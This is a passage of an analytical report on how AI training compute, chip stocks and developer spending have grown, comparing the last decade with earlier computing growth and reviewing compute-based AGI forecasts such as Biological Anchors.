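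Developers also switched to less precise numbers. A 16-bit number takes up half as much space as a 32-bit one, so a chip can fetch twice as many from memory at once, and the circuit that multiplies them can be much smaller. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, training moved from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers between 2019 and 2025, and partly to 8-bit ones.

These changes let chip speed grow faster than Moore's law would predict. The peak speed of the H100, from 2022, is about 630 times that of the GTX 580, the 2010 chip used to train AlexNet. Doubling every two years would have given a 64-fold increase. The extra factor of ten came largely from tensor cores and the shorter number format, as the GTX 580's peak is for 32-bit numbers and the H100's is for 16-bit numbers.

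Gains like these don't repeat every year, so the measured rate depends on the period and on the chips. AI chips in general have improved 1.28× a year at 32-bit arithmetic and 1.38× at 16-bit. In the ten most powerful AI supercomputers, speed per chip rose 1.6× a year from 2019 to 2025, probably because their owners buy the best chips available. If the 1.6× rate also applies to training runs, chip speed accounts for a third of the growth in compute rather than a quarter.

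### More chips

OpenAI calculated the compute of several early models from the hardware used to train them, and the figures it used show how the number of chips grew. The last row of the table lists the assumptions behind the unofficial estimate for Mythos 5 rather than data from a documented run, with chips counted in H100-equivalents.

| Run | Year | Chips | Peak speed per chip (trillion FLOP/s) | Days |
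|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 2 | 1.58 | 5.5 |
| VGG, an image network | 2014 | 4 | 5.1 | 15 |
| Deep Speech 2, a speech recogniser | 2015 | 16 | 6 | 5 |
| Xception, an image network | 2016 | 60 | 8.5 | 30 |
| Search for network designs | 2017 | 800 | 4.2 | 28 |
| Run assumed for Mythos 5 | 2026 | 200,000 | 2,000 | 91 |

Between the first row and the last, the number of chips rises by 5.0 orders of magnitude, speed per chip by 3.1 and training time by 1.2, so adding chips probably contributed more to the growth in training compute over the deep-learning era than all other factors combined.

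Training one model on that many chips required new methods. The simplest approach is data parallelism, in which every chip holds a copy of the network, processes its share of a batch of examples, and calculates how the weights should change. The chips then average their results, apply the same change, and start the next batch. Adding chips makes the batch bigger and the average more accurate, but beyond a certain batch size the extra accuracy hardly speeds up learning. OpenAI thought this was why large projects between 2014 and 2016 used only 10 to 100 graphics chips.

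From 2016, researchers found ways to train with much larger batches and adopted methods that divide easily among many machines. In a search for network designs, each chip can train a different candidate. In expert iteration, the method behind AlphaGo Zero, many chips can play games at once to produce training data for one network.

Large language models are also too big to fit on one chip. At two bytes each, GPT-3's 175 billion parameters take up 350 gigabytes, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. Engineers therefore split the model itself, giving different chips different layers or different parts of one layer. The chips have to exchange results at every step, and without very fast connections, adding chips would mostly increase the time they spend waiting for those results.

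In January 2019, Summit, a US government machine, had the most chips of the ten leading AI supercomputers, with 27,648. By March 2025, xAI's Colossus had the most, with 200,000. It had about seven times as many chips as Summit and over 50 times the performance, so each chip was seven or eight times as fast. Performance across the ten leading systems grew 2.5× a year (90% interval 2.4× to 2.7×). *Trends in AI Supercomputers* attributes this about equally to the number of chips and their speed, which each grew 1.6× a year.

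Training compute grew faster than that, and longer runs explain most of the difference. The performance of company-owned systems, each measured at its fastest number format, grew 3.0× a year. Training time grew 1.4× a year. Multiplying the two gives 4.2×, the same as Epoch AI's preferred growth rate for frontier models since 2018. The exact match is partly luck, because the dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity and about half of the systems behind the 25 largest runs.

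### Longer runs

Training time shows no clear trend in OpenAI's early examples, which took from five days to a month. GPT-3's run in 2020 took about two weeks. Since then, the training time of frontier language models has grown about 1.4× a year (90% interval 1.3× to 1.5×), according to Epoch AI. At that rate, two weeks becomes about 75 days after five years, which is consistent with recent runs of two or three months.

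Hardware has improved so much since GPT-3 was trained that Colossus, Epoch AI's example machine, could complete the whole run in less than two hours. Developers used the faster clusters to train far larger models on more data rather than to finish sooner, and they also let training runs go on for longer.

For a developer that already has a cluster, a longer run is the easiest way to get more compute. It needs no new chips or wiring and creates no new coordination problems for the engineers. But it keeps the cluster from other work for longer and delays the model's release. Epoch AI thinks runs of more than about nine months wouldn't make economic sense, so run length has a limit too.

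### What the growth cost

Using twice as many chips costs about twice as much, and so does running the same chips for twice as long. Newer, faster chips usually cost more too, but their speed has risen faster than their price. Among the leading supercomputers, hardware cost grew 1.9× a year while the number of chips grew 1.6×. The cost per chip, including its share of the network and other equipment, therefore rose about 1.2× a year, while the speed per chip rose 1.6×.

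The same logarithms show how much of the growth came from spending:

| Basis | Growth in compute or performance | Growth in cost | Growth per dollar | Share due to spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier language models since 2020 | 5× a year | 3.5× a year | 1.4× a year | 78% |
| Frontier models, with an older cost estimate | 4.2× | 2.4× | 1.75× | 61% |
| Leading AI supercomputers, 2019–2025 | 2.5× | 1.9× | 1.3× | 70% |

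The top row uses the rates on Epoch AI's dashboard. Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated the 2.4× in the second row, with a 90% interval of 2.0× to 2.9×, which would put the share between 48% and 74%. Their estimate covers researchers' pay, a growing part of the total, as well as computing costs. Even so, spending accounts for more than half of the growth under every central estimate.

Training compute among the top five language models has grown 10,000-fold since 2020. By the dashboard's rates, this is because spending rose about 1,300-fold and a dollar now buys 8 times as much computing.

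Epoch AI has also measured the price of computing directly. Since 2023, a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 1.49 times as much performance each year as the year before, after inflation. Performance per dollar barely improved until mid-2024, then doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips. On average, it doubled every 21 months, the same as the doubling time of training compute before 2010. If budgets had stayed fixed, training compute would probably have kept growing at its pre-2010 pace.

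The slower growth of ordinary supercomputers suggests the same thing. The performance of the fastest machine on the Top500, a ranking of the world's most powerful supercomputers, grew only 1.45× a year from 1994 to 2023. Governments provided most of the money, and their budgets rose slowly. The machines also relied less on chips made for AI. Even among AI supercomputers, performance grew faster for those owned by companies (2.7× a year) than for those owned by governments and universities (1.9×).

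### The compute overhang

Budgets could grow this fast because they started very low. In 2018, OpenAI believed that the largest training runs used hardware costing less than $10 million, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on computer hardware.

Epoch AI calls this gap between available and used computing power a "compute overhang". Epoch AI tentatively suggests that growth slowed around 2018 because researchers had by then closed the gap.

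There is some good evidence that the hardware for larger training runs was available before developers used it. The large language models of 2007 show that the means to train something bigger than AlexNet existed five years before it. The jump from 2 chips to 800 in five years is also what one would expect if the chips were already available.

After 2019, the largest company-owned supercomputers consistently had about ten times the performance that the largest training runs needed. Because this margin was steady, training compute could grow only as fast as clusters and training times combined, about 4.2× a year. Before mid-2020, frontier compute grew 6.9× a year. If clusters and training times were already growing at the later pace, the margin must have shrunk by a factor of roughly 1.6 each year, or about 50 in total between 2010 and 2018. That isn't implausible, but there is no good data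 on AI supercomputers before 2019 to check it.

Summit is hard to reconcile with the simple explanation. It had nearly a fiftieth of Colossus's performance, so at a third of its peak speed it could have done about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a month. That is ten times the compute used to train GPT-3, and Summit was running more than a year before GPT-3 came out. If the overhang includes all existing hardware, it had not run out in 2018.

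But Summit was a scientific machine shared by many fields, and in 2018 it wasn't clear how to train one useful model on 27,000 chips. In its history of the period, OpenAI gives parallel methods as much weight as chips, and by that account larger runs between 2014 and 2016 would have brought little benefit even if someone had paid for them. The overhang probably made fast growth possible, but researchers could use it only as quickly as they learned to spread a model across more chips.

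Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) applies the idea to the years after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. By then, factories were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and they could switch to AI chips without building a new industry first. This helps explain how companies could buy so many chips so soon, but it doesn't explain the slowdown around 2018.

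### Why developers paid

To justify spending billions of dollars on the available hardware, developers needed some reason to expect that a larger training run would produce a better model.

By 2018, OpenAI could already write that in many areas more compute seemed to lead "predictably to better performance". In January 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI put numbers on this in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained language models of many sizes and measured each one's loss, a score for how badly it predicts the next token. The loss *L* fell with training compute *C* along a smooth curve called a power law:

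*L* ∝ *C*^(−0.05).

Each tenfold increase in compute cut the loss by about 11%, since 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89. This held over many orders of magnitude of compute, as long as the model and its dataset grew with it.

An 11% improvement from ten times the compute was valuable to developers, despite being small, because they could forecast it. A company could train a series of small models, fit a curve to their losses, and estimate the loss of a run costing a hundred times more before paying for it.

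In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that developers had been making models too large for the compute they used and training them on too little text. They concluded that the number of parameters and the number of tokens should grow in equal proportion. Since compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens, a developer with a hundred times more compute should train a model ten times larger on ten times more text. Their model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and outperformed a 280-billion-parameter DeepMind model trained with about the same compute.

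Scaling laws probably helped keep training compute growing once it had become expensive, because developers had to justify runs costing hundreds of millions of dollars in a way they hadn't for runs on two graphics cards. The laws predict loss, however, which is not the same as usefulness or profit. Experience also gave developers reason to keep scaling, since Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that about two-thirds of the past decade's improvement in language models had come from scale. Scaling laws can't have started the fast growth, which was about ten years old by 2020, and frontier compute has grown more slowly since they appeared than it did before.

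Commercial success then gave developers more money. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* describes a cycle in which investment pays for larger clusters, the clusters produce better models, and those models attract users and more investment. In its data, companies' share of AI supercomputer performance rose from about 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025.

Competition made it hard for companies to leave this cycle. Second Thoughts counts only five companies that have been able to pay the billions of dollars a leading model now costs, and describes the race between OpenAI and Anthropic as the most important. Compute alone doesn't win the race, though. According to the same article, xAI built one of the world's largest data centres in record time, but by the spring of 2026 was handing it over to Anthropic because xAI couldn't make use of it.

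### Spending in 2026

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified in May 2026 that the company expected to spend $50 billion on computing power that year, up from about $30 million in 2017, according to CNA's *OpenAI projects $50 billion spending on computing power this year, Brockman says*. That is a 1,700-fold increase in nine years, or 2.3× a year. The spending covers all the company's computing, including serving users.

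Anthropic's spending is better documented because the company had to publish its accounts before selling shares to the public. It spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, three times as much as in 2024, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026). Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) gives an increase of $14.4 billion, or 329%, for the first nine months of 2026, which implies a total of about $18.8 billion. Growth of three to four times a year is close to Epoch AI's figure for growth in the cost of training runs.

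Most of this money doesn't go towards serving customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least $5.9 billion of the $8.95 billion that Anthropic spent in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and the company's own use of its models. That is about two-thirds, and the share a year earlier was about half. The filing doesn't show how much of the $5.9 billion paid for final training runs. OpenAI plans a similar split. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company expected training to take nearly $440 billion of the $665 billion it would spend on training and running models by 2030.

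Anthropic earned $0.40 for each dollar it spent on compute in early 2025 and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, so customers now cover much of the cost of its research. It still spent more than it had planned. In the third quarter, compute cost about $10 billion and the company made an operating loss, mainly because it had bought $5 billion of capacity on expensive short-term contracts, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026).

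OpenAI has depended more on investors. Its research and development costs were $7.8 billion in 2024 and $19.2 billion in 2025, more than its revenue each year, according to Jacobs in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*. In February 2026, the company expected to burn $25 billion that year. By December it expected to burn $45 billion, and its spending had accelerated in the second half of the year, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026).

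OpenAI and Anthropic are both planning on a much larger scale. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reports that OpenAI now expects to spend $856 billion on compute and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030, against revenue of about $36 billion in 2026. Some of the increase since February may only reflect a broader definition. Anthropic has commitments of $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, and some of the contracts run for decades. It typically buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so what it can train in a given year depends largely on the demand it expected the year before.

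## The total computing power available for AI

The claim could also refer to all the computing power available to developers for training, rather than the amount used in one run. This total has grown faster in recent years than the world's general computing capacity did in earlier decades, but it has not multiplied by a larger factor in ten years than general capacity did in the previous forty.

### Counting chips from sales

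Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates the total number of AI chips that the main designers have delivered since 2022, because no public register exists. For Nvidia, the largest seller, it starts with the company's reported quarterly revenue from AI computing products. It splits this revenue among chip models using Nvidia's comments to investors, then divides each model's share by an estimated price. For 2024 it assumes that an H100 cost $25,000 to $32,000, so each billion dollars of H100 revenue represents 31,000 to 40,000 chips.

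Nvidia has disclosed enough to check Epoch AI's estimates. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million of the next one, Blackwell, excluding sales to China. Epoch AI's method gives 4.3 million and 2.5 million. Estimates for other chip designers are less certain, especially for Amazon. Most of the uncertainty intervals extend about a factor of 1.5 either side of the central estimate.

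Epoch AI adds up different chips by converting them to H100-equivalents, based on their peak speeds at 8-bit arithmetic. For example, Google's TPU v7 counts as about 2.3 H100s.

The total covers all chips that designers have delivered, including those not yet running. By the end of 2025, they had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). About 16 million were running if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six.

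The total also includes chips that owners have since retired, but this makes little difference while sales grow so quickly. If sales grow 2.5× a year, 60% of all the capacity ever sold is less than a year old, and only 6% is more than three years old.

### Growth in sales and in the stock

Sales are the capacity added in a given period, while the stock is everything added so far. If sales grow at a steady rate for long enough, the stock ends up growing at the same rate. When growth in sales slows, growth in the stock also slows, but later.

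The table adds up Epoch AI's quarterly sales estimates. These start in 2022, so the first row uses a separate estimate of Nvidia's AI chips in operation at the end of 2021. Epoch AI puts the combined speed of those chips at about 3.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, equivalent to roughly 340,000 H100s.

| End of | Sold that year (million H100-equivalents) | Stock (million H100-equivalents) | Growth in the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
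| 2021 | | 0.34 | |
| 2022 | 0.28 | 0.62 | 1.8× |
| 2023 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 3.1× |
| 2024 | 5.3 | 7.2 | 3.8× |
| 2025 | about 13 | about 20 | 2.8× |

Some of the growth in 2024 comes from wider coverage, because the sales data for Amazon, AMD and Huawei begin that year. Epoch AI expects this to have little effect on the trend because, it says, these companies accounted for less than 10% of production in early 2024. In its table, though, they supplied about 25% of the capacity sold in the first quarter of 2024. Sales grew 4.1× from 2023 to 2024 in the full data, but 3.1× for Nvidia and Google alone.

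Quarterly sales grew roughly 6× in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and have grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's figure of 3.3× a year for growth in total capacity since 2022 is a trend fitted to quarterly sales (90% interval 2.7× to 4.1×). Because the trend includes the 2023 surge, it overstates current growth.

Epoch AI says the stock itself tripled in 2025, close to the 2.8× in the table. In November 2026, its *Data Insights* put one-year growth in compute capacity at 2.6×, based on chip sales. Sales and the stock now grow at nearly the same rate, so that figure is a reasonable estimate for either. At 2.6× a year, the stock would reach about 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026.

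Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth has been slowing since 2024, but it isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had recorded no revenue from its newest chips, Rubin, by the end of July 2026. But according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, doubled its shipments between the second and third quarters of 2026 to 2 million H100-equivalents, more than the entire stock at the end of 2023.

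### Did capacity grow a thousand-fold?

In the spring of 2026, Second Thoughts wrote that the world's AI computing capacity had grown 1,000-fold since the beginning of 2022. The sales data show a much smaller increase, from 340,000 to 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, or about 60-fold. If the stock then grew 2.6× a year, the increase by mid-2026 was a little under 100-fold.

A poor estimate of the starting stock cannot explain the gap. For a thousand-fold increase by mid-2026, the world would have needed to start 2022 with only about 33,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, the model before the H100. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 148,000 A100s in February and March 2022 alone.

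The figure may have come from a running total that starts at zero in 2022. That total was only 47,000 H100-equivalents after the first quarter because it excludes chips sold earlier. Measured from that quarter, capacity would appear to have grown more than 400-fold by the end of 2025 and almost 700-fold by mid-2026.

### Who uses the chips

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. They rent much of it out, so the developers of leading models often own few of the chips they use.

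OpenAI has disclosed the most about its use. It has reported that the data centres it rents had an electrical capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates from these figures that OpenAI had about 103,000, 386,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents on those dates. Computing power grew faster than electrical capacity because newer chips do more operations per watt.

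For the conversion, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes that the chips OpenAI starts renting each year match the mix Nvidia was selling, after a delay for installation. A second method divides OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing by rental prices. It gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025, close to the first estimate, and 506,000 for the end of 2024, about 30% more than the first method gives.

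Epoch AI has made similar estimates for four other developers at the end of 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

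Some of these figures rest on thin evidence. The figure for Anthropic depends mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity, about three-quarters as much as OpenAI. Yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year or used cheaper chips.

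Together, the five had about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. That is 38% of the chips in operation if 16 million were running, or about half if only 12 million were. Epoch AI concludes that the five probably used less than half of the world's AI compute.

The rest has many uses. About half of Google's AI capacity goes to its cloud business, which has many customers. By outside estimates, Meta used about half of its chips in mid-2025 to choose which posts and advertisements to show its users. Smaller developers train their own language models, and many companies run models whose weights anyone can download. Other AI systems generate images or support work in biology and robotics.

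Even the leading laboratories use only part of their computing power for final training runs. In 2025, OpenAI used about half its compute to serve users and half for research and development, which includes training, according to Epoch AI. In 2024, most of its research and development compute went to experiments rather than final runs. If that was still true in 2025, final runs used less than a quarter of OpenAI's compute. OpenAI had 10–15% of the world's running AI chips, so its final runs would have used less than 4% of the world's running total.

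### How a run can outgrow the stock

For a while, the largest training run can grow faster than the total computing power available for AI if its developer uses a larger share of the chips or runs them for longer.

The training runs for GPT-3 and Grok 4 illustrate this. They can be compared by how long the entire stock of AI chips, running at 40% of its peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic, would have needed to complete each one.

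| | GPT-3, May 2020 | Grok 4, July 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 3.1 × 10²³ | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | about 1,600× |
| Peak speed of the stock (FLOP/s) | 8.4 × 10¹⁹ | 1.3 × 10²² | about 150× |
| Time the entire stock would need | 2.6 hours | 27 hours | about 10× |

The compute used in the largest run grew about ten times as much as the stock in just over five years. Much of the difference came from longer training. GPT-3's run used the equivalent of 0.8% of the stock for about two weeks. If Grok 4's run lasted three months, it used about 1.2% for that time. The share probably rose more than this because the table exaggerates the stock's growth. The 2020 stock includes only Nvidia chips already in operation, while the 2025 stock includes every chip sold.

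Laboratories can also increase their share of the stock. Assuming chips take three months to install, OpenAI had about 7% of the running AI chips at the end of both 2023 and 2024, and about 10% at the end of 2025. Its share didn't rise in 2024 because its fleet and the stock both roughly quadrupled. It may have risen further since 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, OpenAI's spending on compute is growing 3× a year and Anthropic's 4×. A dollar also buys more computing each year, so their capacity is probably growing faster than their spending, and faster than the stock.

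AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario for AI progress, projects that the global stock of AI computing power will grow 2.25× a year and the leading company's share of it 1.5× a year. Together, these rates imply that the company's compute will grow 3.4× a year. So far, the global stock has grown faster than forecast.

AI companies can't expand their compute much faster than the world total for long, because their share can't exceed 100%. In an illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together begin with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their capacity every year, while the world total triples. Their share grows by a third each year, so it doubles in about two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, their compute can grow only slightly faster than the total.

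### Forty years of computing capacity

Almost no AI hardware existed before 2010, so the natural baseline for the forty years before the past decade is the total capacity of the world's general-purpose computers.

The standard source is Hilbert and López (2011), *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information*. It found that the world's general-purpose computing capacity grew 58% a year from 1986 to 2007, doubling about every 18 months, and reached 6.4 × 10¹⁸ instructions per second in 2007. An instruction is not the same as a FLOP, but if one instruction counts as one FLOP, about 6,500 H100s could match all the world's general-purpose computers in 2007 combined.

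Growth of 58% a year is 0.199 orders of magnitude a year. Over forty years, that is

40 × 0.199 = 7.9 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 88 million.

The forty years before the decade ending in 2025 run from the end of 1975 to the end of 2015. Hilbert and López measured only 21 of those years, so the calculation assumes that capacity also grew 58% a year in the 11 years before their data and the eight years after.

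The ten-year figure for AI chips also needs extrapolation, because Epoch AI's data on Nvidia's chips begin in 2017. The stock grew about 370-fold between the end of 2019 and the end of 2025, or 2.7× a year. The stock of Nvidia chips alone grew 2.3× a year from 2019 to 2024, while sales across all designers have grown 3.3× a year since 2022. Ten years of growth at 2.3× or 3.3× a year would multiply the stock by 4,100 or 150,000, which is 3.6 or 5.2 orders of magnitude.

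AI capacity therefore grew faster than general computing had, at 1.8 to 2.6 times the rate when measured in orders of magnitude a year. But its total growth over ten years was smaller than general computing's over forty, by a factor of nearly 600 at best. To match that growth, the stock of AI chips would have had to grow 6.2× a year for the whole decade. Sales grew about that fast in 2023, but the stock has not grown that fast in any year since 2019.

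This result doesn't depend on the exact baseline rate. If general computing capacity had doubled only every two years, it would have grown by 6.0 orders of magnitude in forty years, which is still more than the highest estimate for AI chips.

### Why the baseline matters

Recent growth in AI chips looks especially fast next to growth in general-purpose computers because AI chips started from very little. A new kind of hardware can multiply many times over while adding little to the world's total computing capacity. At the end of 2017, Nvidia's AI chips had a combined speed of about 2.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, less than half the 2007 figure for general-purpose computers. If general-purpose computing kept growing 58% a year, those AI chips made up about 0.5% of the world's capacity in 2017.

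Taken most literally, "all compute available" includes every computer in both periods, since people can still train models on ordinary ones. Extending the 58% annual growth rate gives about 2.5 × 10²⁰ operations a second for general-purpose computers at the end of 2015 and 2.4 × 10²² at the end of 2025. AI chips add about 2.0 × 10²² FLOP/s to the later figure. The total grew about 180-fold, or 1.7× a year, only slightly faster than before.

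That estimate is the roughest, because it extends the 1986–2007 trend by 18 years and adds counts of instructions to counts of FLOP. General computing may well have slowed after 2007. If it doubled only every two years from then on, the total grew about 230-fold over the ten years, which is still far below the forty-year multiple.

| Last ten years | Previous forty years | Orders of magnitude, ten against forty | More added? | Faster pace? | Larger multiple? |
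|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | general-purpose computers | 3.6–5.2 against 7.9 | yes | yes, 1.8–2.6× | no |
| all computers, including AI chips | general-purpose computers | about 2.2 against 7.9 | yes | slightly, 1.1× | no |
| AI chips | AI chips | 3.6–5.2 against no meaningful figure | yes | undefined | undefined |

The last row has no forty-year multiple because the stock of AI chips was practically zero at the start. Counting from the first few chips would give an enormous multiple, and starting later could give a small one. The only conclusion that holds for every baseline is that the world added more capacity in the last ten years than in the previous forty. As with single training runs, this would also have been true if growth had continued steadily at the old pace.

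## What the growth implies for AI forecasts

Forecasters use the growth in training compute to estimate when AI might match people at practically all intellectual work, a level they call artificial general intelligence (AGI). Their main argument requires that training compute is growing much faster than it once did, which is true, but not that it grew more in the last ten years than in the previous forty.

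### The orders-of-magnitude argument

The argument starts from the premise that an AI system's capability depends mainly on its effective compute, which combines the amount of computation with the quality of the algorithms. Epoch AI defines this as the number of FLOP that developers would have needed for the same performance if algorithms hadn't improved since a base year. A model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP using methods ten times as efficient as those of the base year has an effective compute of 10²⁷ FLOP.

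Scaling laws support this premise for a model's loss, but the link to useful abilities is looser. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* estimates that a tenfold increase improves a model by about one standard deviation of human performance, enough to take an average test-taker past 84% of the others. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by about that much on exams, with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute. This comparison is weak evidence for a general rule, and Redwood Research puts large error bars on its estimate.

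Nobody knows how much effective compute AGI needs. Carl Shulman suggested some limits in his 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*. The computation in a fruit fly's brain over one minute is probably too little. Repeating evolution by brute force is probably far more than enough, because training adjusts every weight in a useful direction instead of relying on random mutations. Shulman said that in the 2000s he would have spread his probability fairly evenly across the many orders of magnitude between these limits, with some on 10²⁵ operations, some on 10³⁰ and some on 10³⁵.

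Developers now increase training compute by each order of magnitude several times as fast as they did before 2010. If the training compute needed for AGI is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude within some range, the chance of reaching it in a given year is proportional to the number of orders of magnitude crossed that year, so the chance is unusually high while growth is fast.

### A worked example

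Suppose AGI needs between 1 and 20 more orders of magnitude of effective compute, with a 5% probability for each whole number. Effective compute doubles every two years in a slow decade and grows tenfold every year in a fast one.

| | Slow decade | Fast decade |
|---|---|---|
| Orders of magnitude crossed | 1.5 | 10 |
| Chance of reaching AGI, if the range is 20 orders of magnitude | 7.5% | 50% |
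| Chance of reaching AGI, if the range is 40 | 3.75% | 25% |

The fast decade is 6.7 times as likely to produce AGI as the slow one, whichever range of possible thresholds is right. However, doubling the range halves the chance in each decade. Data on compute growth can support the comparison between decades, but the 50% figure comes from an assumption about how far away the threshold might be.

The same assumptions imply a long wait if the decade of fast growth ends without success. In the last year of that decade, developers cross one of the eleven remaining orders of magnitude, so the chance of success that year is 9%. If growth then falls back to the slow pace, developers cross 0.15 orders of magnitude a year out of the ten that remain, and the annual chance drops to 1.5%.

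### From Cotra to Aschenbrenner

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Biological Anchors* was the landmark forecast of this kind. She used biology to judge which amounts of compute were more likely to be enough, rather than spreading probability evenly. Scott Alexander explains her method in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026).

Cotra began with the roughly 10²³ FLOP used to train GPT-3, then the most advanced model, and projected how fast effective compute would grow. She estimated the amount AGI would need in several ways. Some estimates started from the computing power of the human brain and varied the length of the tasks a model would have to learn, from seconds to years. The most extreme used the computation done by all animal brains over evolutionary history. She took a weighted average of these "anchors" and calculated when effective compute would reach it. Her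 median date for AGI was in the early 2050s, though by 2022 she had moved her own estimate to 2040. In 2023, Tom Davidson extended the model to include AI speeding up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

Shulman's version had no such anchors. He expected compute growth over the following ten years or so to cover about half of the remaining distance to brute-force evolution. An even spread over that distance put about half of his probability on AGI arriving in that period, assuming it arrives at all. He also allowed for direct evidence. In 2005 he would have lowered the odds for the next five or ten years because nothing then looked close to AGI. By 2023, the rapid progress of language models was a reason to raise them.

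Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the argument famous in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, part of Situational Awareness (2024). He had once thought it arbitrary to single out the present decade, but changed his mind when he decided that the uncertainty should be spread over orders of magnitude rather than years. He expected effective compute to grow by about five orders of magnitude in the four years after GPT-4 and by more than ten over the decade, compared with 1 to 1.5 per decade under Moore's law at its best. He concluded that AGI was on course for 2027. If it hadn't arrived by the early 2030s, he expected a "long, slow slog" from then on, because budgets can't keep growing and specialised chips can't keep improving at the current rate.

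### Where Biological Anchors went wrong

By early 2026, most forecasts put AGI between the late 2020s and the 2040s, and a date in the 2050s looked too late. Alexander traces the error to Cotra's growth rates, using work from 2025 in which John Crox compared the two models' assumptions with Epoch AI's measurements.

| Growth a year | Expected | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | about 2.8× (implied by the other two) | 3.6× |
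| Algorithmic efficiency | about 1.3× | 3.0× |
| Effective compute | 3.6× | 10.7× |

At 3.6× a year, effective compute takes nearly 22 years to grow by twelve orders of magnitude, about the increase the forecast required. At 10.7× a year, it takes less than 12 years.

Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and the price of computing. They left out the growing length of training runs, which could explain most of the error in physical compute. Correcting only their forecast of algorithmic efficiency would have raised the expected total from 3.6× to 8.3×, closing about three-quarters of the gap on a logarithmic scale.

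That share depends on a doubtful number, though. Alexander gives 3.6× for both the expected growth in effective compute and the measured growth in physical compute. If the first figure is a mistake and the expected growth was lower, physical compute accounts for more of the forecast error.

Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of her model. She relied mainly on a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who took six image-recognition models dating from 2012 to 2019 and retrained each until it matched AlexNet's performance. The newest needed about 44 times less compute than AlexNet had, and the requirement halved about every 16 months. Cotra suspected that progress towards AGI would be slower, because researchers can't directly optimise for a system that nobody has built. She assumed that efficiency would improve by about 30% a year,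 which would halve the compute needed every 32 months.

Her caution explains less than a third of the algorithmic error. Even a 16-month halving time gives 1.7× a year, far below 3.0×. The larger problem was measuring progress by the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 model. Alexander reports later research in which the apparent speed of algorithmic progress varied tenfold with task difficulty. Matching AlexNet was easy by 2019, so researchers had already found most of the savings available.

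Crox also put Epoch AI's growth rates into Davidson's model, which had predicted full automation of the economy around 2040. The new rates alone moved that date to late 2034. Crox got to about 2030 only by also estimating that the AI systems of 2024 could already do about 2.5% of the work of AI research, which cut the effective compute needed for full automation from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. Faster growth accounts for only about half of the shift, and the rest depends on that guess. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had criticised Cotra for treating inputs such as algorithmic efficiency as single values instead of ranges. That made her model overconfident, and it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those that forecasters now consider most likely.

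### How much comes from algorithms

Epoch AI estimates that scale accounts for about two-thirds of the improvement in language models, which leaves about a third for algorithms. The measured rates in the table give algorithms a larger share, 46% of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale, with physical compute supplying the other 54%.

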